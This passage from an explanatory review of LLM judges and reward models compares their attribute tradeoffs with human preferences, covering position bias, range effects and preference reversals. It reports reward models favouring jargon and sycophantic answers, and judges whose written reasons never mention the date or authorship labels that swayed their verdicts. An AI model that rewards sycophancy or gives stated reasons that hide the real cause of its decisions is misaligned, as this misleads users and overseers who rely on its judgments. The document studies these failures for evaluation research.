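A gap in these rates may arise partly because reward models are more consistent than people, as with the simulated survey respondents. A reward model that adds a tiny bonus for jargon and otherwise scores the two versions equally will choose the jargon every time, while people with the same slight preference might choose it only 55% of the time. Consistency is a poor explanation for the sycophancy gap, though, because people were evenly split and so had no overall preference for a more consistent judge to exaggerate.

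The training data explain some of the reward models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four models. When only one response in a pair used a list, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was 0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

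Their remedy was to retrain the reward models on edited pairs, which reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the retraining, these reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often. The losing answer in each edited pair always has the feature, so training on the pairs lowers the feature's weight even when that weight is already right or too low.

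This is the strongest direct comparison of models and people, because both reacted to the same controlled edits. But neither had to accept a less accurate answer to avoid jargon, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy they would trade for less jargon.

### Do judges see the same differences?

*JudgeProfile*, a September 2026 study led by researchers at Meta, used existing responses on a much larger scale. It covers 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, 21 LLM judges and 87 attributes, ranging from factual accuracy to humour. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate questions, chose which response had more of each attribute. The team asked every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, and kept the answer only if it was the same both times. This took 182.7 million calls to the models.

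Pairs of judges agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons when they picked different winners, and on 91.9% when they picked the same one. These figures exclude two small models that chose whichever response was shown second about 80% of the time. In one case, 8 judges preferred home-workout plan A and 11 preferred plan B. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found plan A more insightful. The judges seem to have disagreed about whether insight matters more than specific detail.

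A small human study found the same pattern. Seven people compared 23 pairs of responses, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21 pairs, two people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. The team had picked pairs with easily visible differences and asked about only two or three attributes for each. People also chose a winner before judging the attributes, which may have influenced those judgments. The study shows that people can agree on the attributes and still disagree on the winner, but not how often they do.

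The 85.9% figure counts only the attribute questions that both judges answered consistently. When two judges picked different winners, only 22% of the questions met that condition. Counting only the first answer to each question lowered agreement on attributes to 76.5%, almost the same as agreement on winners (76.7%). So the judges mostly agree about differences that are clear enough for their answers to stay the same when the order changes.

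The average also hides low agreement on some of the attributes that matter most. The table uses all 21 judges.

| Attribute | Agreement when judges pick the same winner | Agreement when they pick different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

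The drop in the last three rows has two plausible explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The judges may pick different winners because they disagree about which response is accurate. Or a judge may prefer a response for some other reason and then credit it with being more accurate, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Different perceptions don't fully explain why judges pick different winners. In *JudgeProfile*, when two judges both gave clear answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Requiring 40 shared attributes lowered the first figure to 7.5%, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from attributes on which one judge gave no clear answer.

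### How much the fitted weights differ

The team then fitted a logit for each judge that predicts its winners from its own attribute answers, with one weight per attribute. Each judge's weights were reproducible, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when the team split the data in half and fitted each half separately. Between judges, the weights correlated at only 0.609 on average. If all the judges had shared the same true weights, sampling noise would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.944.

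The judges' weights still differed when the team refitted them using the majority's answer for each attribute, so the differences don't seem to come from each judge reading the attributes in its own way. The average correlation between judges was 0.575 after refitting, slightly lower than before. Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on a correct final answer, while Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy.

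Yet these differences had little effect on most verdicts. The logit predicted 82.2% of a judge's winners on average when it used that judge's own weights, and 79.9% when it used the weights of another judge, Qwen3.5-27B. The equal-weights theorems suggest that this gap should be small when good qualities tend to occur together.

The weights can't be turned into slopes, because the logit includes only which response has more of an attribute, not how much more. A response counts as "more accurate" whether it avoids a trivial error or a dangerous one. The team asked the judges how large each difference was but hasn't analysed their answers.

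### Why a fitted weight isn't a causal slope

Even with amounts instead of directions, weights fitted to existing answers can be wrong about what an edit would do. Suppose a judge scores answers as

$$S = 3c + w + 2\ell$$

where $c$ is correctness, $w$ is warmth and $\ell$ is length. With length held fixed, its slope of correctness in terms of warmth is 3, exactly like the doctors'. But in the auditor's pool, warmer answers tend to be longer, so that $\ell = 0.5w + e$, where $e$ is unrelated to correctness or warmth. Substituting this into the score gives

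$$S = 3c + 2w + 2e$$

An auditor who measures correctness and warmth but not length will therefore find weights of 3 for correctness and 2 for warmth, and a slope of 1.5. The extra weight on warmth comes from length. In general, the fitted weight of an attribute is its true weight plus the effect of any unmeasured attributes that vary with it.

The fitted weights predict how the judge ranks answers from that pool, but they mislead a developer who wants to know what happens when an answer becomes warmer without becoming longer. Training can also separate qualities that used to go together. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the model's answers became more confident.

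Measuring length as well fixes this example, but it creates a different problem if the attributes are closely related. The variance of a fitted weight grows by a factor of

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of that attribute's variance that the other attributes predict. This is the variance inflation factor. If warmth and length correlate at 0.95, the factor is about 10, so the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large as they would be without the correlation.

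*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), a study of what reward models learn from preference data, leaves out any feature whose factor exceeds 5. This steadies the remaining weights, but they absorb the missing feature's influence, as happened with length. *JudgeProfile* instead penalises large weights, which splits the weight equally between two attributes if they always point to the same response. It has 11 attributes related to correctness, so the weight on "final-answer correctness" may be only a fraction of the weight a judge gives correctness overall. Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy, but this doesn't show that it would accept a kinder answer with a serious mistake.

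Revel and colleagues studied a small, older reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, marking each of 19 features as present or absent. They then regressed the reward on these features, comparing responses to the same prompt.

| Feature | Effect on reward before training on the dataset | Effect after |
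|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Being harmless lowered the reward before training, but afterwards it raised the reward about 2.6 times as much as being eloquent did. This clearly shows how training changed the relative weights, but the 2.6 compares two labels, and nobody knows how eloquent a response must be before GPT-4 Turbo labels it eloquent.

They also had another language model rewrite the tone of 1% of the pairs while trying to keep the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a significant effect. When the response that people had chosen became less positive, the odds that the reward model would stop preferring it rose by 13%. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, even though eloquence was among the strongest features in the regression. Both results could hold,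 since the sample was small and the two tests measure different outcomes, but they suggest caution about reading 0.81 as the reward an answer would gain from being rewritten more eloquently.

Some of the reward model's apparent errors may be errors in the human labels. After training, the reward model ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. Where it had done so both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label on only 34% of pairs. Where the reward model had matched the label both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label on 86%.

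### People and judges on the same answers

Citations make it easier to compare fitted weights, because a computer can count citations the same way whether a person or an LLM is judging. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from the SciArena dataset, each labeled with a human researcher's preference. They had four LLM judges choose between the same answers, then fitted a logit model to the human choices and one to each judge's choices. The predictors were the number of citations, how evenly they were spread over sources, the age of the sources, the answer's length and how much unique content it had.

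The table shows how much an increase of one standard deviation changes an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points. The last row, which isn't in the paper, is one effect divided by the other.

| | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | −12.8 |
| Diversity that makes up for one standard deviation more citations | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

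Skywork trades one attribute for the other at almost the same rate as people do, although its effects are nearly four times as large as theirs and so look very different on either attribute alone. Llama is closer than Skywork to people on the number of citations but much further from them on the tradeoff.

This is about as close as the published figures come to comparing a judge's slope with people's, and the comparison is fragile. The human effect of diversity is small and uncertain, so dividing by it gives a very uncertain ratio. The weights also come from existing answers, and Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. They controlled for length and content, and no variance inflation factor reached 2, but answers with fewer citations may be better in ways that nobody measured.

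The same study shows that a judge's apparent bias can depend on the dataset. On SciArena, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while people showed no clear preference. On a second dataset, ResearchQA, which had only 169 usable pairs, an extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points when people judged and by 5.9 to 11.2 points when Llama, Gemma and Qwen did. Adjusting these judges to favour length less would have moved them further from people's preferences on ResearchQA.

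People in ResearchQA also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. The LLM judges showed no comparable effect, but unlike the people, they couldn't open the cited sources.

Hou and colleagues then edited the reference lists and left the answers unchanged. All four judges were 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer an answer when its references had wrong publication years or shuffled words in their titles. Wrong years in the past lowered the preference more than years in the future did, although a paper can't have been published in the future. So the judges react to details of citations, but perhaps not because they check whether the citations are valid. The study doesn't report people's reactions to the same edits.

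Hou and colleagues warn that choosing an LLM judge by its accuracy or correlation with people "risks obscuring idiosyncrasies of individual judge models". The Skywork and Llama columns show two such idiosyncrasies, as one judge exaggerates people's preferences and the other balances them differently.

### Can a developer change the weights?

*JudgeProfile* kept each judge's attribute answers but reweighted them to fit each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges compared, but with all the labels, fine-tuning was better for three of them.

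Part of the gain comes from quirks in the labels. The sample from RM-Bench always pairs a plain correct response with an elaborate wrong one, so a judge can do well by learning to prefer plain responses. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points. The labels in the other datasets also differ on verbosity. The more verbose response matched the reference label 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, so weights fitted to one dataset's labels may be wrong for another's.

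A more common approach is to describe the criteria in the prompt. The team gave four judges a rubric with the six attributes that had the largest weights in the fit to the reference labels. To see whether the judges' weights moved towards the target, they used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of weights:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the signs of the weights and the ratios between them all match. Multiplying a judge's weights by a constant doesn't change it, so a more consistent judge gets no advantage.

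| Judge | Accuracy without and with rubric | Cosine similarity without and with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8%, 66.8% | 0.59, 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7%, 68.1% | 0.60, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8%, 73.3% | 0.51, 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9%, 68.1% | 0.70, 0.72 |

All four judges became more accurate. The smallest is the one mentioned earlier, whose weights moved away from the target, but it would be a mistake to read too much into this case. When the team reweighted the same judge using only the six attributes, its accuracy rose further, to 68.6%, and the cosine similarity again ended below its starting value, at 0.57, so the drop isn't specific to rubrics.

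Cosine similarity can also be high when an important tradeoff is wrong. It is 0.89 between the doctors' weights of 3 and 1 and the medical judge's weights of 1 and 1, despite the threefold difference in slope. When correctness and warmth are unrelated, cosine similarity equals the correlation between the doctors' scores and the judge's, so it has the same weakness as overall agreement.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses this measure to compare language models with organisations. It draws on the lens model, a psychological method that infers from someone's past decisions how much each piece of information counted. In their first study, Weller and Barkett took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described each case by 45 yes-or-no facts, and fitted weights to the court's decisions and to those of ten language models. The models'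 cosine similarity with the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini.

The models were then told which facts had counted strongly, moderately or weakly in the court's decisions. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose by 0.91 to about 0.70, while the models that already resembled the court barely changed. Across models and prompts, similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.85, so in this setting a model's overall agreement with the court was a good guide to how similarly it weighed the facts.

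In the second study, which used historical credit decisions from Germany, the five models' weights bore little resemblance to the bank's before any guidance, with similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. On a balanced sample of cases, their accuracy was between 44% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Describing the bank's weights to the models helped a little, but no model's similarity rose above 0.21.

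The models followed only part of the description. The share of their weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, closer to the bank's share. The share on whether the applicant was a foreign worker fell for four of the five models, although the bank had used that factor. Matching the bank more closely there might have meant copying discrimination, so a mismatch with the reference can be an improvement. These models were deciding cases instead of grading text, and their near-chance accuracy on credit suggests that the task was hard for them whatever weights they used.

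### A reward model described in words

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a search for rubrics that reproduce the preferences of an existing reward model. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and an LLM judge applies each one to pairs of responses. A rubric scores well if the judge's preference probabilities are close to the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and the prompt for the next round includes feedback on earlier attempts.

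They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model ranked concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, second and accuracy fourth, and described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for the second ranked accuracy second, behind giving users exactly what they had asked for. The two groups had seen different prompts and responses, so their preferences may not explain all of the difference.

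That phrase about inaccuracies is a claim about a tradeoff, and the method gives some evidence for it but doesn't measure the tradeoff's size. On new pairs, the best rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model matched its preferences about 76% of the time. The rest are unexplained, and a rubric with a different order of priorities might fit equally well. Midway through the search, some rubrics for the experts' reward model included numerical weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. Later rubrics mostly dropped the weights and matched the reward model better, so there is little reason to trust 30 to 20 as the rate at which it trades one against the other.

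A rubric of this kind is most useful for deciding what to test. An auditor could take an answer that contains complete code, write a version that only explains the idea, and add errors to the original until the reward model scores the two equally. Without the rubric, the auditor might not think to try that pair.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Asking a judge for its reasons is the easiest method but the least reliable. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this in *The Silent Judge* using false labels. They gave a judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and said that one text in each pair dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. They then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

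On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label. Labels about the author also affected both judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They favoured texts labelled as human most, then those labelled as AI-generated, then those labelled as from an unknown source. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its written reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

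*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with six judges, found the same gap with some exceptions. The table shows by how many percentage points swapping the dates moved each judge's choices, and how often its reasons mentioned the date.

| Judge and task | Shift in choices | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions | 30 | 0% |
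| Qwen3-235B, questions | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, questions | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B, stories | 31 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |

Gemma's choices shifted by about the same amount on both tasks, but it mentioned the date only when judging answers to questions. A judge's openness on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its openness on another.

Preferring the newer answer can be reasonable for an explanation, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but that reason hardly applies to a short story. The judges had to give each verdict before explaining it. They all date from 2024 or 2025, and explanations from newer models that reason at length first may reveal more. Still, the explanations alone would not have revealed a 71-point effect.

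A model's stated reasons can also overstate how much a factor mattered. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the weights fitted to the models' decisions showed that, on average, the models relied on it less than the bank had.

People's ratings also only partly match their stated priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritised a quality favoured responses from models that other people saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. Length, formatting and signs of refusal, which the survey didn't mention, were at least as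 closely related to the ratings as those measures.

People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But how people ranked the seven qualities didn't predict the weight they gave to length. Someone may know that they want an informative answer without knowing which features of a text make it seem informative. So if an auditor asks the doctors how much more they value correctness than warmth, their sincere answer may not match the trade-off their choices show.

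## Are tradeoffs stable enough to measure, in models and in people?

A slope describes a judge only if it stays about the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping two answers or rewording an instruction without changing its meaning. If such a change moves the slope from 1 to 3, the slope reflects the question as much as the judge. *JudgeProfile* found very similar fitted weights in two halves of each judge's data, but both halves used the same prompts, so the weights might still change with the wording. The doctors' slope may also depend on how the auditor asks.

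### Twelve models choose portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve language models to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The model had to reply with a single token, "A" or "B", without reasoning first.

Seven of the models have open weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read their logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. The logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" is the log odds of choosing A over B, so a single run shows how strongly the model prefers one portfolio over the other. Buchanan and Foster mostly estimated the odds from repeated choices for the five closed models, which come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

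They modelled the value of a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, as

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

Here $\beta$ is a tradeoff slope, the number of percentage points of return that make up for one more unit of the risk term in brackets. All twelve models were risk-averse, with a positive $\beta$, but Ministral 3 8B's slope of 0.0114 was nearly four times Qwen3 8B's 0.0031. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. A chooser with a $\beta$ of 0.0076 would be indifferent between them, so one with Qwen's slope would prefer the second portfolio and one with Ministral's would prefer the first.

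Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests of whether the choices fit a stable set of preferences. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What it requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.76 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | If it favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C | 0.86 to 1 |
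| Continuity | Its preference switches somewhere on a gradual path from a worse portfolio to a better one | 1 for all |
| Reflexivity | It gives two identical portfolios equal odds | 0 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models did well on tests of return and risk but badly on tests of presentation. When shown two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put about 95% or more of the probability on one label. This is harmless in itself because either choice gives the same portfolio. The last test is more worrying because half the models averaged about 0.5 or less, and a score of 0.5 on one comparison means that the useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three.

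### Why rankings can hold while slopes move

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preference isn't, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is nearly indifferent. They checked how often each open model picked the same position, and so a different portfolio, after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be about equally good.

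Overall agreement mostly depends on pairs that aren't close, so it can stay high despite this kind of instability. A measured slope becomes unreliable, because the auditor finds it by looking for the point where the judge is indifferent. Suppose the medical judge, which scores answers as $c + w$, adds 0.3 points to whichever answer comes first. The auditor takes the vague answer about warfarin, which is half a unit less correct than the accurate one, and adds warmth until the judge is indifferent. This takes 0.8 units of warmth if the vague answer comes second, which implies a slope of 1.6, and 0.2 units if it comes first, which implies a slope of 0.4.

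Although the slope has changed fourfold, few verdicts would change. If the pool is normally distributed and correctness and warmth correlate at 0.5, the order matters only when the two scores are within 0.3 points of each other, as they are in about 10% of pairs.

However, the slope stays the same if a change in strength scales the effects of both attributes equally. Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings of their prompt, one that listed the figures compactly and one that used neutral synonyms. The table gives $\beta$ for four of the seven open models.

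| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

With the compact list, a point of return moved Gemma 4's log odds 22% less than before, but its slope barely changed. Llama's slope fell by a factor of about 60, which took it from the second most risk-averse of the seven open models to the least. That drop was more than 20 times the standard error of Llama's original estimate, which was 0.0004. Standard errors of this kind cover only the scatter within one wording. Using a different sample of portfolio pairs changed no open model's slope by more than 12%.

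An auditor using only the tests in the first table would have missed the problem with Llama. It had the best score of all twelve models on both reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives, while Gemma 4 had the worst score, or tied for it, on each. This is probably because both scores depend on the size of changes in the log odds. Llama's log odds hardly respond to anything, moving by 0.04 for each point of return, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. A model that gave every option equal odds would score perfectly on both tests and have a slope of zero. An auditor should therefore re-estimate the slope itself under each change.

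In the four models that Buchanan and Foster let reason first, the bias towards one position grew. Two slopes fell by more than 40%, and the other two rose by about a quarter.

Training worked better. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen slopes, 0.0001 and 0.0045, with extra penalties for responding to position or to a useless third option. On new pairs, the estimated slopes were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates missed their targets by three or four standard errors, but these differences are tiny compared with the effect of rewording on the original model. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 in both versions. They didn't report how the retrained models respond to rewording.

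### When swapping the answers reverses the verdict

A reward model scores each response separately, so neither the order of two responses nor the presence of a third can affect its scores. Both can affect the verdict of an LLM judge that compares answers in one prompt.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

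Random error alone can't explain a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge prefers one answer but picks it only with probability $p$ each time. The two verdicts then differ with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

If the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, its two verdicts will be for different answers whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.88. Rates below 50%, like those of Llama and Qwen, could come from random error, a milder position bias or both.

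The usual remedy is to average over the two orders, but how well this works depends on what the auditor averages. Suppose the content of answer X gives it an advantage of 0.5 in log odds, and coming first adds 2 while coming second subtracts 2. The log odds of choosing X are then 2.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second, and they average to 0.5, the effect of the content. But if the auditor sees only one verdict per order, X probably wins once and loses once, which counts as a tie. If the auditor repeats each order many times, X wins about 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, and the auditor can recover the 0.5 by converting those rates to log odds and averaging them.

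When a judge's verdict reverses after the two answers swap positions, counting it as a tie stops position from favouring either answer. But as Awuni and colleagues point out, this also discards any real preference on those pairs. In their study of whether judges favour answers from their own model family, the effect was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs and 21.1 points over the pairs whose verdict didn't reverse. They warn that the second figure isn't a corrected estimate, because it comes from a selected subset.

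A judge that always picks the first answer looks exactly indifferent on every pair, so an auditor could find an "indifference point" at any amount of warmth. A slope from such a judge means little without its reversal rate.

### People who choose and people who match

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described the prominence effect, in which people give the more important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. One of their experiments compared two road-safety programmes. Programme X would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while programme Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. X therefore costs about $614,000 for each additional casualty it prevents.

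When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X. Other groups saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X. So most people who chose between the programmes valued preventing a casualty at more than $614,000, while most who filled in the missing figure valued it at less.

That experiment compared different groups, but the effect also appears within the same person. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an earlier study in which participants adjusted pairs of options until they considered them equal. In a later session, they chose between the same options and tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute. If the matches had captured their preferences, participants should have favored neither option.

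Tversky and his coauthors suggested that this happens because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, while matching forces people to work out amounts. A similar difference appears between choosing gambles and pricing them. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, people chose a likely small win about as often as an unlikely large one. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% still asked a higher price for the other bet.

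A later experiment found that only 10% of such reversals came from circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The other 90% came from people ranking the options differently when they priced them than when they chose between them. Like the models in the portfolio study, people were fairly consistent within one type of question and inconsistent when the presentation changed.

An auditor should therefore put the same type of question to the judge and the doctors. If the doctors choose between answers while the judge grades them one at a time, the doctors' slope for correctness may be higher just because choosing favours the more important attribute. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings favour that attribute less than choice does but more than matching does. None of these experiments involved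 language models, so a judge's slope may shift between formats by a different amount.

Slovic goes further and concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. If so, there may be no single slope for the auditor to find. The strongest counterevidence in the same review is two market experiments that eliminated preference reversals by combining repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. Doctors who have practised a comparison and seen the consequences might have steadier slopes than people making it for the first time.

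### Weights that ignore the range

A weight has no meaning without a range, so the auditor can't get weights just by asking the doctors how important each attribute is. If the auditor scores each attribute from its worst to its best value among the available answers, an attribute that hardly varies should get a small weight, however important it is in general.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example with three cars. The buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The prices differ by only $200, but rescaling gives the cheapest car 10 points for price and the most expensive 0. The table shows the total scores with no correction, a partial correction and the full correction for the narrow price range.

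| Car | Price | No correction | Partial correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord's first score, but the weights give 3.0. The Cavalier is the worst car on everything except price, yet still wins after the partial correction.

People rarely make the full correction. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) measured how far people adjust their weights, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The average was 0.34, according to Monat. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared different ways of asking people for their weights. The adjustment was 0.12 when people were asked directly about importance, 0.62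 when they compared the whole swing from worst to best on each attribute, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit tradeoffs. The 0.62 is about the same as the partial correction in the table.

The doctors' slope of 3, measured in standard deviations, should likewise fall to 1.5 in a pool where warmth varies twice as much. If they still say that correctness is three times as important, their implied tradeoff doubles to six old units of warmth per unit of correctness. An LLM judge's rubric that gives accuracy 70% of the weight is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify the range over which each quality varies.

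Monat recommends fixing the ends of each scale in advance, using the best and worst values the decision-maker can imagine, and not changing the weights afterward. An auditor can do this by tying each unit of warmth to sample answers and using the same samples for every pool.

### Rules that have no slope

Some people won't trade at all beyond a certain point. One doctor may veto any answer that states a dangerous falsehood, however warm it is. Another may reject every answer below some level of correctness and then pick the warmest of the rest. The psychologist Amos Tversky's "elimination by aspects" describes people who discard options on one attribute after another until one remains.

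An auditor can fit a slope to such choices without noticing the problem. Suppose a doctor will trade one unit of correctness for one unit of warmth when the error is minor, but never accepts a dangerous error. For minor errors, the log odds of choosing the warmer answer are $2(m - 1)$, where $m$ is the warmth on offer per unit of correctness lost. The auditor's correctness score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, so the auditor pools all the pairs and estimates the slope as the $m$ at which the doctor picks the warmer answer half the time.

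| Share of pairs with a dangerous error | Apparent slope |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.26 |
| 40% | 1.80 |
| 50% or more | None |

The doctor's rule is the same in every row. The apparent slope is too high for minor errors, and it wrongly implies that enough warmth would make up for a dangerous error.

An auditor can expose the veto by offering much more warmth. If the doctor had a true slope, the share of pairs in which they pick the warmer answer would approach 100%. With a veto, if 20% of the pairs contain a dangerous error, that share levels off at 80%. The auditor can then check what the pairs in which the doctor still rejects the warmer answer have in common.

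To check for thresholds, the auditor can improve an answer in small steps and have the judge compare each version with a fixed alternative. The log odds that the judge prefers the improved answer rise gradually if the tradeoff is smooth and jump if there is a threshold. The continuity test in the portfolio study is similar, but it checks only that the log odds change sign somewhere along the path, which they would also do at a sudden jump. The models' perfect scores on that test therefore don't rule out thresholds.

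Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, propose a rule between a veto and a full tradeoff. Let $d_i$ be the difference between a new option and the current one on attribute $i$. The chooser prefers the new option if

$$\max_i d_i + M \min_i d_i > 0$$

When the new option is better on some attributes and worse on others, the rule prefers it only if its largest gain is more than $M$ times its largest loss. If the only attributes are correctness and warmth, and $M = 1.5$, a loss of one unit on either must be offset by a gain of more than 1.5 units on the other. If one answer gains between 0.67 and 1.5 units of warmth for each unit of correctness it loses, the rule prefers neither answer. If the chooser then picks at random, a logit fitted to a balanced set of pairs would give a slope of 1 and treat the whole undecided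 range as noise.

With more attributes, small gains on several of them don't combine to offset a loss on another. An answer that is one unit less correct but one unit better on each of five other qualities still fails, because its largest gain is only one unit. An auditor can test for this by putting the same total gain first in one attribute and then spreading it over several.

The evidence for this rule comes only from simulations. Dubey and colleagues report that it disagreed with a weighted sum on 86.5% of 5,000 random pairs with three attributes. That looks too high, because if the attributes are independent, one option is better on all three in a quarter of the pairs. Both rules must pick that option, so they can't disagree on more than about 75% of pairs.

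### Whose slope is the reference?

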